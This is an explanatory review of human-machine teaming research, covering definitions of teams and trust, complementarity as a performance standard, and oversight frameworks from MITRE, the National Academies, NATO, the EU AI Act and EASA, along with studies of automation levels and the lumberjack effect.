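# Human-machine teaming: design frameworks for trustworthy AI and formal theories of joint performance

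## What is a human-machine team, and when does it count as working?

A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more AI or automated systems that depend on each other's work in a shared task. It could be a radiologist and a program that marks suspicious spots on scans, a flight crew and its automation, or an office team and a software agent that files its bug reports. Engineers, psychologists and computer scientists study these teams under several names, including "human-AI teaming" and "human-autonomy teaming", and much of their work has a military purpose. Some researchers study how to design the team, including who should do what, how far people should depend on the machine, and how control should pass between them. Others try to predict or measure whether the team does better than its members would separately. Both kinds of research need definitions of "team" and "better",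 but researchers haven't agreed on either.

### What makes a combination a team

The usual definition of a team, which comes from psychology, is a group of interdependent members, each with their own role and responsibilities, who come together for a particular goal. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), written by a committee of experts concerned mainly with military operations, adopts this definition. The committee does not count an infantry soldier's gun, helmet and map as team members because, although the soldier depends heavily on them, they have no interdependent part in the work. It also does not count a group of people as a team if each person reports separately to an officer and takes separate orders back.

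On this view, a machine counts as a team member if it takes on a role, works interdependently with the other members and acts with some autonomy. Autonomy, as the committee uses the term, always depends on whom the machine is independent of and what it can do independently. Space hardware that switches itself into safe mode when it detects certain conditions has high autonomy for that one action, though it need not be intelligent.

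Team members can be interdependent in different ways. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, use a scale from the psychology of human teams. Interdependence is pooled when members contribute without interacting, sequential when one must act before another can, reciprocal when members go back and forth one-to-one, and intensive when everyone works jointly as a unit. They sorted the experiments in 53 papers by this and other characteristics, such as who leads and how members communicate, and found five main types of team, all described by the same label. In 34 of the papers, the team was one person and one AI. The person's most common job, in 18 studies, was to accept or reject a recommendation and make the final decision.

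Hughes and Habli doubt that findings about one type of team apply to another, and they seem right. In one experiment in their sample, one person accepts or rejects an AI's labels for images. In another, three people and an AI rescue survivors in the video game Minecraft. Results from the first are weak evidence about the second.

### Teammate or tool?

A person who accepts or rejects a machine's recommendations looks much like a person using a tool. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks designers should treat the machine as a tool. In *Human Centered AI* (2021), he expects future technologies to be "supertools and active appliances" rather than teammates, partners or collaborators. He also likes the word "tele-bots" for devices under human control. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book on the subject, he writes that a perfect teammate sounds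 appealing but asks whether users will end up "misled, deceived, and disappointed".

Shneiderman's worry about expectations draws on Clifford Nass, whose experiments at Stanford showed that people respond socially to humanlike computers. Nass later concluded, with Victoria Groom, that robots fail as teammates because the label encourages people to treat the machine as filling a human role, and they react badly when it cannot. Shneiderman adds that the metaphor leads designers to copy human abilities when the machine has better ones. One rescue robot, for example, described its video images to the operators in text messages, when a photo would have conveyed more detail faster. He also cares about who is responsible for the result, since computers are never liable. He finds it instructive that the US Air Force switched from calling its drones "unmanned" to calling them "remotely piloted", which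 makes clear that somebody is responsible.

The National Academies committee replied to Shneiderman, granting that his arguments have merit and that the AI systems of the time fell substantially short of the criteria for an effective teammate. It kept the word "team" because the need to coordinate grows as a machine becomes more capable, and researchers have spent decades working out how team members adapt, back each other up and share information. The committee said the word does not imply that members are equal in capability, responsibility or authority. It preferred to compare human-machine teams to human-animal teams. A search dog is a useful member of a rescue team, though no one expects it to search as a person would or to give the orders.

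The two sides therefore agree more than their vocabulary suggests, since both want people in control and advise against making machines humanlike. Their remaining disagreement is partly empirical and concerns how the word "teammate" affects people who hear it. Most users will never read a committee's stipulation that the word does not imply humanness.

Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, interviewed 17 users of an AI agent that a large technology company had placed in the chats and documents of more than 20 of its teams. The agent had its own account, could act without a request, and had instructions to be friendly and social. One team gave it a name and female pronouns, but a user elsewhere objected, "My teammates are humans." Another user observed that colleagues take time to explain things to a junior member but expect an agent to be useful from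 the start. The agent also tagged a vice-president in 16 separate engineering bugs because it could not distinguish people who belonged to the organisation from those who worked on the bugs.

The interviewers deliberately picked enthusiasts and critics, so the study cannot show how common either reaction is. The agent had both a friendly persona and the "teammate" label, so it is also unclear which of them raised users' expectations. Still, the interviews partly support both sides. Users did take "teammate" as a claim that the agent would behave like a person, as Shneiderman feared. Much of what went wrong was poor coordination, which is the committee's subject. The agent had much the same access as a colleague but little information about how its colleagues worked.

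Bruni and colleagues, who build human-machine systems, describe the argument over the word "team" as "quite sterile" and propose "sidekick" instead. Shneiderman lists "sidekick" among the appealing words that may mislead. It is reasonable to keep "team" as a research term for interdependent work but to be wary of using it to describe products.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Whatever people call the machine, they have to decide how much to depend on it. Writers often confuse three terms related to that decision: trust, trustworthiness and reliance. Suppose someone has a train to catch and an old wristwatch. Trust is the person's willingness to depend on the watch when they cannot be sure it is right. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the watch that justify depending on it to catch a train, such as keeping good time and not stopping without warning. Reliance is what the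 person does, such as leaving when the watch shows ten past eight, checking it against a phone first, or ignoring it and leaving early.

People can trust a machine that is unreliable, or rely on one they distrust. The owner of a watch that stopped overnight may trust it fully until they miss a train. Someone who distrusts an accurate watch may still go by it because they have no other clock. So a questionnaire about trust does not measure whether people followed the machine, and neither their answers nor their behaviour shows whether following it was wise.

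The National Academies committee argues that trust depends on how performance compares with what people expected. It gives the example of an analogue watch. People don't trust the watch less for lacking a smartwatch's functions, because they expect it only to tell the time. The committee proposes measuring an AI system's "over-promise rate", roughly the fraction of relevant situations in which the system fails to meet expectations. Developers can lower the rate by improving the system or by promising less. Calling a system a "teammate" could raise the rate by raising expectations, even if the system itself did not change.

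### Better than what?

To decide whether a team works, a researcher needs something to compare it with. Suppose an inspector and a machine both sort boxes into sound and defective. The inspector alone sorts 80% of them correctly, and the machine alone sorts 90% correctly. When the machine recommends and the inspector decides, they sort 86% correctly.

The team scores 86%, six percentage points above the first baseline, the human alone. Improving on the human alone is called augmentation. The team is four points below the second baseline, the machine alone. The third baseline is the better of the two members, which here is the machine again. Beating it is called complementarity, or synergy in some papers, and this team does not achieve it.

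Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, state the condition formally. Write *L* for the loss, a measure of error over a set of cases. The team achieves complementarity when

*L*(team) < min{ *L*(human), *L*(machine) }.

If the loss is the share of boxes sorted wrongly, the inspector's loss is 0.20, the machine's is 0.10 and the team's is 0.14. The condition fails because the team's loss is not below the machine's. The "better" member is the one with the lower loss over the whole set, even if the other does better on some boxes.

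It may seem odd that an inspector with such a good adviser ends up below the adviser. Some further arithmetic shows how it happens. Assume that the two go wrong independently of each other. Out of 1,000 boxes, they then divide like this:

| | Inspector right | Inspector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine right** | 720 | 180 |
| **Machine wrong** | 80 | 20 |

The inspector and the machine disagree on 260 boxes, of which the machine gets 180 right and the inspector 80. An inspector who always follows the machine gets those 180 right, and the team scores exactly the machine's 90%. To beat the machine, the inspector must get more than 180 of the 260 right, by correcting some of the machine's mistakes on the other 80 without overruling it too often when it is right. The team at 86% got only 140 of the 260 right. Ferrario and colleagues call the target "appropriate reliance": people follow the machine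 when their own first answer was wrong and the machine's was right, and keep their own answer when the machine's was wrong. They add that a team need not choose between the two answers. A person and a machine estimating a price can settle on a figure between their first guesses, as two people might.

The right baseline depends on what would happen without the team. If the law forbids the machine to decide alone, its 90% accuracy is not an option, and going from 80% to 86% is a real improvement. If the machine could do the job alone, involving the inspector adds 40 errors per thousand boxes. A study that compares the team only with the unaided human would show the same improvement in both cases.

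The National Academies committee sets the higher standard, that an effective team raises performance "beyond that of either entity". The committee judges that this requires people to be able to understand and predict the AI system, develop appropriate trust in it, make accurate decisions from its input, and exert timely control over it. These requirements are expert opinion, and the committee gives no measurements of how much each one matters. Ferrario and colleagues note that experimenters still struggle to achieve complementarity.

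### Accuracy, reliability and safety

Complementarity only requires a team to do better than either member alone, so a team can achieve it and still perform poorly. A person who is right on 55% of yes-or-no questions and a machine that is right on 60% achieve complementarity if together they are right on 62%, which is still too inaccurate for a hospital. Ferrario and colleagues point out that the criterion also ignores the size of the gain and the time and effort people put in to get it. Researchers can compute it only once they know the right answers, so it can't help the inspector with the box now on the belt.

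Average accuracy also hides reliability, which is whether performance holds up from one day, place or kind of case to the next. If a machine sorts the same number of boxes each day, getting 99% right for nine days and 9% on the tenth, when a supplier changes the packaging, it averages 90%. A machine that scores 90% every day has the same average but is very different to work with. Averages can also mislead across groups of people. Ferrario and colleagues warn that a gain over the whole dataset can mask failures within a subgroup.

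Safety depends on how much harm errors do, and some errors do more harm than others. Suppose the boxes contain brake parts. The machine alone makes 100 errors in 1,000, and in 30 of them it passes a defective part. The team makes 140 errors but passes only five defective parts, because a suspicious inspector rejects many good ones. The team is then less accurate than the machine but safer for drivers. With other numbers the comparison could go the other way, and a factory could not tell from the accuracy figures alone which case it was in.

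Some writers therefore require more than accuracy from a working system. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, call an AI system effective when it is "performant, safe, ethical, and legally compliant", and they make human operators responsible for keeping it so during use. They criticise the older approach, in which a human supervises an automated system, for favouring control of technical performance and neglecting other kinds of risk.

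### Keeping a person for accountability

An organisation may keep a person in the team even when doing so does not improve accuracy, or reduces it. The National Academies committee reports general agreement in the field that the human should be in charge, both because people are legally and morally accountable for their actions and because they work better when they are closely engaged. Only the second reason concerns performance. US Defense Department policy from 2012 illustrates the first. It requires that commanders and operators be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement applies whether or not their judgement improves the hit rate.

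The same reasoning could lead a court or a hospital to prefer the team, at 86% accuracy, to the machine, at 90%. A patient can ask a doctor for reasons, and a regulator can discipline the doctor. Anyone who chooses the team on these grounds ought to know that it makes 40 more errors per thousand decisions.

The benefit of having a person oversee a machine also depends on whether that person can affect what happens. A NATO working group cited by the committee concluded that meaningful control requires freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time to engage with it, sufficient understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. An inspector who has two seconds per box and no way to stop the belt can be blamed for a bad brake part but could not have stopped it from being shipped.

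## What do the design frameworks ask designers to do?

Nearly all the design frameworks published by research institutes, military bodies and regulators aim to ensure that a person can understand what the machine is doing and overrule it. For example, an inspector can stop a conveyor belt only if someone has installed a stop button and left enough time to press it. Some frameworks are lists of values with a checklist attached, some are engineering requirements, and a few are law or may become law. They differ less in their aims than in how much of the work they leave to the designer.

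### Smith's framework

Carol Smith studies human-machine interaction at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which does much of its work for the US Defense Department. In *Designing Trustworthy AI*, Smith (2019) observed that people in AI talked a great deal about ethics and trust but had few frameworks to use when building a system. She based her own on existing ethical codes and good practice in software engineering and human-computer interaction, with government systems that affect large populations particularly in mind.

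*Engaging with Ethics to Make Trustworthy Experiences* (Smith, 2022), a set of slides, explains the framework's four themes. A system should be accountable to humans, with people keeping ultimate control and making the final decision when someone's life, health, quality of life or reputation is at stake. If the system makes a significant decision, people must be able to get an explanation of it and to override, appeal and reverse it. The development team must also define explicitly which responsibilities belong to the system and which to people.

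Under the next theme, awareness of "speculative" risks and benefits, the team should think through misuse and unwanted consequences in advance. It should then write a plan covering who can report abuse, to whom, and whether someone can turn the system off. The system should also be respectful and secure, which covers privacy, data rights, robustness, and values such as fairness and accessibility. The last theme is that the system should be honest and usable. It should identify itself as an AI system, and its makers should be open about its known biases and "overcommunicate" its problems.

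Smith illustrates this with SmartPackage, a system that tracks a household's online orders, photographs deliveries and manages returns. Defining responsibilities means deciding whether the system or the customer adds a new shop, and which of them determines when to send an alert. Respect and security raise questions about who can see the pictures of someone's front door. None of these questions is technically difficult, but a team that never asks them will probably end up accepting the software's defaults.

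Much of the framework therefore consists of activities that prompt teams to ask questions. Smith suggests conversations about who the system could hurt, what it must not be allowed to do and how it shifts power. In "abusability testing", the team imagines how people might misuse the product, including from the point of view of often marginalised groups. Another exercise has the team invent an episode of the dystopian television series *Black Mirror* about its product. Usability tests with real users can then show whether people understand how the system works. An accompanying checklist is meant to start discussions and help teams put "do no harm" into practice.

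Teams that use the checklist have to find a set of ethics elsewhere. Smith (2019) claims that the framework will guide teams to trustworthy systems "when used with a set of technical ethics", and gives the example of the Montréal Declaration, a Canadian statement of ten principles that include well-being, equity, solidarity and democratic participation. Teams need such a set because the framework requires them to value fairness but doesn't define it. Suppose a hospital builds a system to order its waiting list. Two teams could both complete the checklist honestly even if they defined fairness differently, with one calling the system fair if it makes the same number of mistakes for rich and poor patients, and the other only if both groups wait equally long.

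Adopting a declaration doesn't settle that dispute, since "equity" is about as vague as "fairness". Smith favors adopting one partly because shared principles help people from different cultures agree, counterbalance industry pressure, and give team members explicit permission to question what they are building. An engineer who objects to a feature can at least point to principles the team has already accepted.

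Robinson and Hanna (2023) repeat Smith's themes almost word for word in slides on responsible AI in the US Defense Department. This reuse shows the themes' lasting influence, but it is little evidence of whether teams that follow the framework build better systems. A few projects have begun to test this for other frameworks, such as *PADTHAI-MM* (2024), a nine-step method for designing decision aids for intelligence analysts.

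### From principles to requirements

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, criticises frameworks built on principles. It finds that the same few ideas recur across them under different names, and that they can be too abstract to act on (MITRE, 2024). It asks what a software team would do differently if someone told it to "make sure the AI is fair and governable". Smith's activities partly answer this by giving the team tasks it can carry out. But they end in discussion and a plan for dealing with risks, and a programmer still has to work out what to build.

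McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) wrote an earlier MITRE document, the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, to give programmers more direct guidance. They saw that people rarely used the wealth of published advice to design operational systems. They reviewed the research literature and rewrote its advice as general requirements. Most of the requirements begin "The automation/autonomy shall", and most cite the article behind them.

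The requirements fall under ten themes: observability, predictability, directing attention, exploring the solution space, adaptability, directability, calibrated trust, common ground, information presentation and design process. Observability is whether people can see what the machine is doing and how far it has got. Predictability is whether they can tell what it will do next. Directability is whether they can redirect, stop or override it. Common ground is whether people and machine work from the same picture of the goals and the situation.

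The machine must keep track of its own tasks and the human's, and must notify the human when the level of automation changes, because their responsibilities may change with it. It must also show when people can rely on it, when they should watch it more closely, and when its performance is not acceptable. The operator must be able to take partial or full manual control, and a failing system must degrade slowly enough for the operator to recover.

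A stronger requirement is that the machine must let operators exceed its normal limits when they judge it necessary. Designers disagree about this. On Airbus airliners, for example, software keeps pilots from exceeding certain limits in normal flight.

No single system should meet all of these requirements, and McDermott and colleagues warn that some contradict each other. For example, a machine that behaves as its operator expects "under all circumstances" may adjust poorly to how busy the operator is. Much of the guide is therefore a three-step method for choosing and adapting the requirements.

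The first step is to interview people who do the job. The guide sets a minimum of three to five experts for each role, so a system for a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager needs at least nine interviews. Each takes about 90 minutes. The interviewer describes the planned system, asks about the hardest parts of the work, and then spends an hour on questions tied to the themes. For example, the interviewer asks the expert to recall a time when they were confused about what their system was doing, and to say what they would *not* want a robot colleague to do.

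Next, the team sorts the interview notes by theme. Finally, it writes requirements, starting either from the general list or from what the experts said. One requirement on the general list is that operators can redirect the automation's tasks. For an autonomous telescope, McDermott and colleagues turn this into two requirements specific enough for a programmer to implement: the operator must be able to change the scan pattern, and to redirect the telescope if it starts to close its dome.

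The method has some weaknesses. The experts know the current system, which may have no autonomy, so they have to imagine how they would work with the new one, and their guesses may well be wrong. Interviewers are also told to reassure the experts that autonomy will not replace them, which interviewers may be in no position to promise.

The guide includes a way to check a finished design. In July 2017 the MITRE team tried it on Advanced IMPACT, a military prototype for directing several unmanned vehicles at once. The check began as a questionnaire, but people's answers got shorter and less useful as they worked through it, so the guide recommends an interview instead. The results were specific enough for developers to act on, unlike a general finding that the system lacked transparency. Users could see from a progress bar what the software agent was working on, but when the system started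 a task for the vehicles by itself, the task appeared on the list without explanation and users had to find out why.

### Conditions on the person

Other frameworks describe what the people in the team must be able to do, without specifying how to design the product. Examples are the National Academies committee's four conditions for an effective team and the NATO working group's five conditions for meaningful human control.

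Both lists include understanding, prediction and timely control. The committee adds appropriate trust and accurate decisions because it wants an effective team, while the working group adds freedom of choice because it wants somebody to be genuinely in control. The working group's definition of meaningful control mentions achieving the best possible outcomes, but none of its five conditions requires the person to choose well, so an operator could have a free choice, plenty of time and a full grasp of the situation and still pick the wrong target.

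The committee's conditions can also seem to hold, on paper, when NATO's condition of free choice fails. For example, a claims handler may understand the company's AI system, trust it about as much as it deserves and be able to cancel its decisions with one click, but have a manager who reprimands anyone who cancels more than 2% of them. No change to the software would give the handler a free choice. The machine's designers often control only part of what these lists require, and the rest depends on staffing, training and management.

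Neither list includes thresholds. "Time to engage with the system" might be two seconds for a collision warning and two days for a loan. "Appropriate trust" is hard to define at the design stage because trust changes with experience. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) therefore treats trust as something the team manages while it works.

The committee also reports three tenets from NASA that are closer to a product specification. The person and the automation should communicate with each other about goals and reasons, the automation should be transparent about what it is doing and why, and the operator should have an interface for reassigning tasks during the work.

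### What military testers can measure

The US Defense Department has to decide whether such systems are ready for use, so it needs tests as well as principles. Its policy on autonomous weapons requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, which leaves testers a lot to interpret. According to the National Academies committee, the policy requires broader human involvement than real-time control: people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it in real time. The committee says the policy also requires adequate training and an interface that trained operators can readily understand. Testers can check whether operators understand an interface, but it is much harder to test whether a commander's judgement was "appropriate".

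The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the department, prepared a briefing for the people who run these tests, *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021). Its premise is that human-machine teams had never undergone the department's test and evaluation process. Evaluators were used to testing equipment, and now had to test teams whose performance also depended on the people in them.

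Two years later the department and the Software Engineering Institute launched a centre to develop methods for measuring calibrated trust, or trust that matches what the system can do. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* reports that no established standards existed for testing or measuring it. By then, calibrated trust had been among McDermott and colleagues' requirements for several years. The department would have had no agreed way to check whether a contractor had delivered it.

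### Rules with legal force

Most of these frameworks are voluntary, but Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will be binding once it applies. It requires companies that provide "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

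- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely, with a button or something similar.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data: at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. Few other frameworks specify how many people should be on the team.

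Article 14's list resembles NATO's but explicitly mentions automation bias. It has no separate condition about time, although a court might well decide that someone with two seconds per case cannot oversee anything "effectively". The wording on bias is weak because a provider only has to enable people to remain aware that they may over-rely on the system, which a warning on the screen might arguably do. People can know about a bias and still fail to resist it, and Article 14 does not require the provider to measure whether overseers catch the system's errors.

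None of this binds providers yet. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

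Aircraft have their own regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, which sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. In its newest wording, from a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA distinguishes four levels:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information automatically, with no link to a decision |
| 1 | Helps people to gather information, analyse it or decide |
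| 2 | Makes decisions or acts automatically, under human oversight |
| 3 | Runs operations with limited or no human intervention in real time |

Software that suggests an airport for an emergency landing would presumably be Level 1. If it chose the airport and turned the aircraft towards it while the crew watched and could object, it would be Level 2. At Level 3 the crew might not be involved at all.

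In March 2024, the second issue of EASA's guidance introduced Level 2 as "human-AI teaming". *EASA AI concept paper*, which is a reader's explanation of the guidance and not the agency's own text, says the level covers both cooperation, in which the AI helps a person reach the person's goal, and collaboration, in which the two pursue a shared goal. It uses "teaming" only for collaboration, so a claim that a cockpit system is "certified for teaming" could mean either the whole level or collaboration alone.

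EASA's guidance is detailed, and its second issue runs to 283 pages. EASA has since put a third issue out for consultation, which extends the guidance to Level 3 and to further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The guidance is not binding. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes the first step towards binding rules, a 2025 proposal on Levels 1 and 2 that covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to the regulations for each part of aviation.

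The proposal follows the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Act requires the European Commission to take those requirements into account when it makes aviation rules, although Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft. Something like Article 14 should therefore eventually apply to cockpits through EASA.

### The frameworks compared

The table covers what each framework specifies. "Handover" includes any transfer of control between machine and human, including an override.

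| Framework | Roles | Trust | Handover | Measurement | Left to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | Explicit split of responsibilities; people make the gravest decisions | Honesty about biases and problems | Override, appeal and reversal | Usability tests, checklist | The ethics, and what counts as fair |
| McDermott and colleagues | Machine tracks its own and the human's tasks; human stays in command | Reliability shown for each situation; few false alarms | Manual control, gradual failure, notice of changes | Interviews about a design's strengths and gaps | Which requirements apply, and nearly all numbers |
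| National Academies | Human in charge | "Appropriate" trust | Timely control | Comparison with each member alone | How to meet the four conditions |
| NATO working group | Human with freedom of choice | No separate condition | Time and ability to change the system's behaviour | None in the five conditions | How much time and understanding is enough |
| US Defense Department | Human judgement over the use of force | Measurement methods under development | No demand for real-time control | No established standard for calibrated trust when its centre began work | What "appropriate" judgement means |
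| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Human overseer; two for remote biometric identification | Awareness of automation bias | Override, reversal, safe stop | No pass mark | What is proportionate |
| EASA levels | Authority rises with the level | No separate condition in the levels | Oversight at Level 2, little or none at Level 3 | Levels classify authority, not performance | Which tasks to automate |

The frameworks focus most on roles, but mainly on who is in charge. Few help a designer decide who should do which part of the work, and engineers have separate methods for that, such as interdependence analysis. The bigger gap is in measurement. The National Academies committee says the whole team should outperform either member alone, which is a clear standard. But no framework in the table gives numbers for its conditions, so someone must add them before a team can be tested against those conditions.

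### Making "predictable" testable

Prediction makes a good example because it appears in the MITRE guide and in both lists of conditions. McDermott and colleagues require a machine to be predictable, meaning that it "matches the expectations of the operator", but they don't say how to measure this or what score is good enough. Suppose an observatory with their autonomous telescope wants to know whether its operators can predict what the telescope will do. The numbers that follow are invented.

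The observatory first has to decide how far ahead operators need to predict. The guide's interview questions include one on whether the expert is predicting minutes, hours, days or weeks ahead. Suppose the operators answer that they need about five minutes, because saving an observation before the dome closes takes that long. In that time, the telescope can do one of three things that matter to them: continue scanning, change its scan pattern, or close the dome.

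For the task, the observatory can collect recordings of real nights and pause each one at some point. The operator looks at the normal control screen and has 15 seconds to choose which of the three will happen next. The score is the number of correct answers.

It would be a mistake to pick the moments at random. If the telescope just carries on scanning in 95 moments out of 100, an operator who always answers "carry on" scores 95% without ever foreseeing a closing dome. The test should therefore contain equal numbers of each outcome and score them separately. The finished requirement might read:

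> After standard training, operators shall be able to predict from the normal control screen what the telescope will do in the next five minutes. In a test of 20 operators, at least 18 shall each correctly predict at least 9 of 10 continued scans, 9 of 10 changes of scan pattern, and 9 of 10 dome closings.

An operator is very unlikely to pass by guessing. One who picks among the three answers at random has about a 1 in 2,800 chance of getting nine or more of the dome closings right, and one who always answers "close" fails the other two groups.

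The mark of nine in ten is a judgement about how much harm the surprises do. If the dome closes 200 times a year, an operator at that level is surprised about 20 times. An observatory that loses one photograph each time can probably accept that, but a hospital with an automated drug pump could not. Testing 20 operators is also a compromise. If exactly 18 of them pass, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all operators who would pass runs from about 68% to 99%. An observatory that needs more certainty has to test more people.

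The choice of recordings matters as much as the pass mark. The guide requires predictability in all circumstances. No test can cover them all, but the observatory can at least include recordings from nights when storms, failed sensors or other problems made the telescope behave oddly. It should also repeat the test after a major software update, since the update may have changed the behavior operators had learned to predict.

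Passing the test would show only that operators can predict what the telescope will do. They might correctly predict that it will close the dome too late and let in the rain. A separate trial would be needed to show whether they can then stop it, and whether operators and telescope together lose fewer observations than either would alone.

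## How should work and authority be divided?

Even when operators can predict what a telescope will do, the observatory still has to decide which jobs to give the telescope and which to leave to the operators. Engineers call this function allocation. It covers who performs each part of a task, who checks it and who may veto the result.

The best-known starting point is a list from 1951. The psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, who were planning research for American air traffic control, compared what people and the machines of the day seemed to do better:

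| People | Machines |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Doing repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Remembering a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
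| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Engineers nicknamed the approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Parts of the list look dated, since computers now store far more than anyone can remember and are better at recognising many patterns. But even an updated list would be a poor guide to dividing a task.

Suppose a hospital has a program find suspicious spots on scans, because the program never tires, and has a radiologist judge whether each spot matters. If she looks only at the marked spots, nobody judges a tumour the program missed. If she searches the whole scan to catch such misses, she is still doing the job the program was supposed to take over. A list that scores searching and judging separately does not show this problem.

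In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) similarly criticize task allocation in general. They argue that handing out tasks ignores the joint work at the heart of collaboration, and note that the best team member for a task may change with the situation.

Allocation by comparison also needs a lot of data. Fitts's group knew that comparing people with machines properly would take a research programme. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning quote an engineer named Price, who wrote in 1985 that allocation methods relied on large quantities of performance data specific enough to fit a new design. Price said such data did not exist and probably never would. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him more than 30 years later.

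The National Academies committee still divides work partly by comparing the strengths of people and AI. It would give AI the work that needs fast computation or a large memory, and give people the key decisions and adaptive planning. But it also wants roles to overlap, so that team members can back each other up or take over when one is absent. The work therefore can't be split cleanly, because a person can hardly take over a job they have never done.

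### Stages and levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can set the level of automation separately for each stage, from fully manual to fully automatic.

In a hospital, for example, a monitor might pick out a patient's abnormal readings, software might combine them into a diagnosis and then recommend a drug, and a pump might deliver it. The hospital can automate some of these four stages and not others. It could fully automate diagnosis but leave the treatment to the doctor, or let the doctor diagnose and have software propose the treatment.

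Most of the authority lies in the third stage, choosing an action. At a low level of automation, the software lists several drugs and the doctor picks one. At a higher level, the software picks a drug and starts the pump unless the doctor vetoes the choice within a minute. At the highest level, it picks the drug and starts the pump with no input from the doctor.

Parasuraman and colleagues propose that designers choose levels of automation by first considering the effects on the person's performance. Automation can change the person's workload, make them complacent, erode their skills and reduce their situation awareness, which is their knowledge of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Designers then consider secondary criteria, such as how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision would do. For example, a pump that gives vitamins could reasonably have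 more authority than one that gives morphine, because a wrong dose would probably do less harm.

The model has no formula for weighing these criteria against one another. If a higher level of automation halves a nurse's workload but leaves her less aware of how her patients are doing, the designer has to decide whether it is worthwhile. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is stricter in its design standard *Automation* (2003), telling designers to automate a function only if this improves performance without reducing human involvement. Whether designers can often achieve both is an empirical question.

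### What happens when the automation fails

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a later stage, or a higher level within a stage, as a higher degree. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions once by degree of automation and once by results, treating two results as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings agree perfectly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they have no relation.

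While the automation worked, people generally performed better with more of it (the correlation, tau, averaged 0.51 over 16 experiments). When it failed and people had to do the task by hand, those used to more automation generally did worse (an average of −0.34 over nine experiments). Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29 over 11 experiments), although four experiments found no effect and two found a rise. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall further.

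The loss seemed worst when automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. For the experiments that crossed this boundary, Onnasch and colleagues reported a tau of −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if those people may have to take over. Their advice is plausible, since a doctor who has been choosing the treatments is in practice and knows the patient.

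However, the −0.90 figure is much less reliable than it looks. Six experiments crossed the boundary, but only two measured performance after a breakdown, with taus of −0.82 and −1. Two of the four people who wrote the meta-analysis had also worked on both experiments. Tau also doesn't measure how much worse people did. If an experiment has two conditions and finds a significant difference, its tau is 1 or −1 whether the difference is two seconds or two minutes.

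Jamieson and Skraaning object instead that most of the participants were students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and the participants were clearly doing their own jobs in only two. One of these, with airline pilots, found that more automation improved routine performance, but it did not test a breakdown. The other, with air traffic controllers, tested a breakdown and found that the degree of automation had no effect on anything it measured.

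*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) lists automation experiments in realistic simulators going back to 1997, and its subtitle describes four of them as studies "on the road to disillusionment". In one experiment, licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full control-room simulator, with four levels of automation for their procedures. More automation had no significant effect on routine performance or workload, and the operators' situation awareness rose, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. But Jamieson and Skraaning's first summary of the results gives no figure for performance after a breakdown, which matters most for safety.

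Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested the trade-off directly in a simulator study with expert operators and concluded that it was absent. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that weaknesses in the simulation, measures and results limited what anyone could conclude. They were defending their own meta-analysis, but they have a point. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, especially in a small study, and studies of scarce experts tend to be small.

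Neither side has tested enough experts in enough breakdowns to settle the matter. A designer could sensibly treat the lumberjack effect as a risk and test for it with the people who will use the system, but the pooled figures are not a sound basis for deciding how much automation a control room can safely have.

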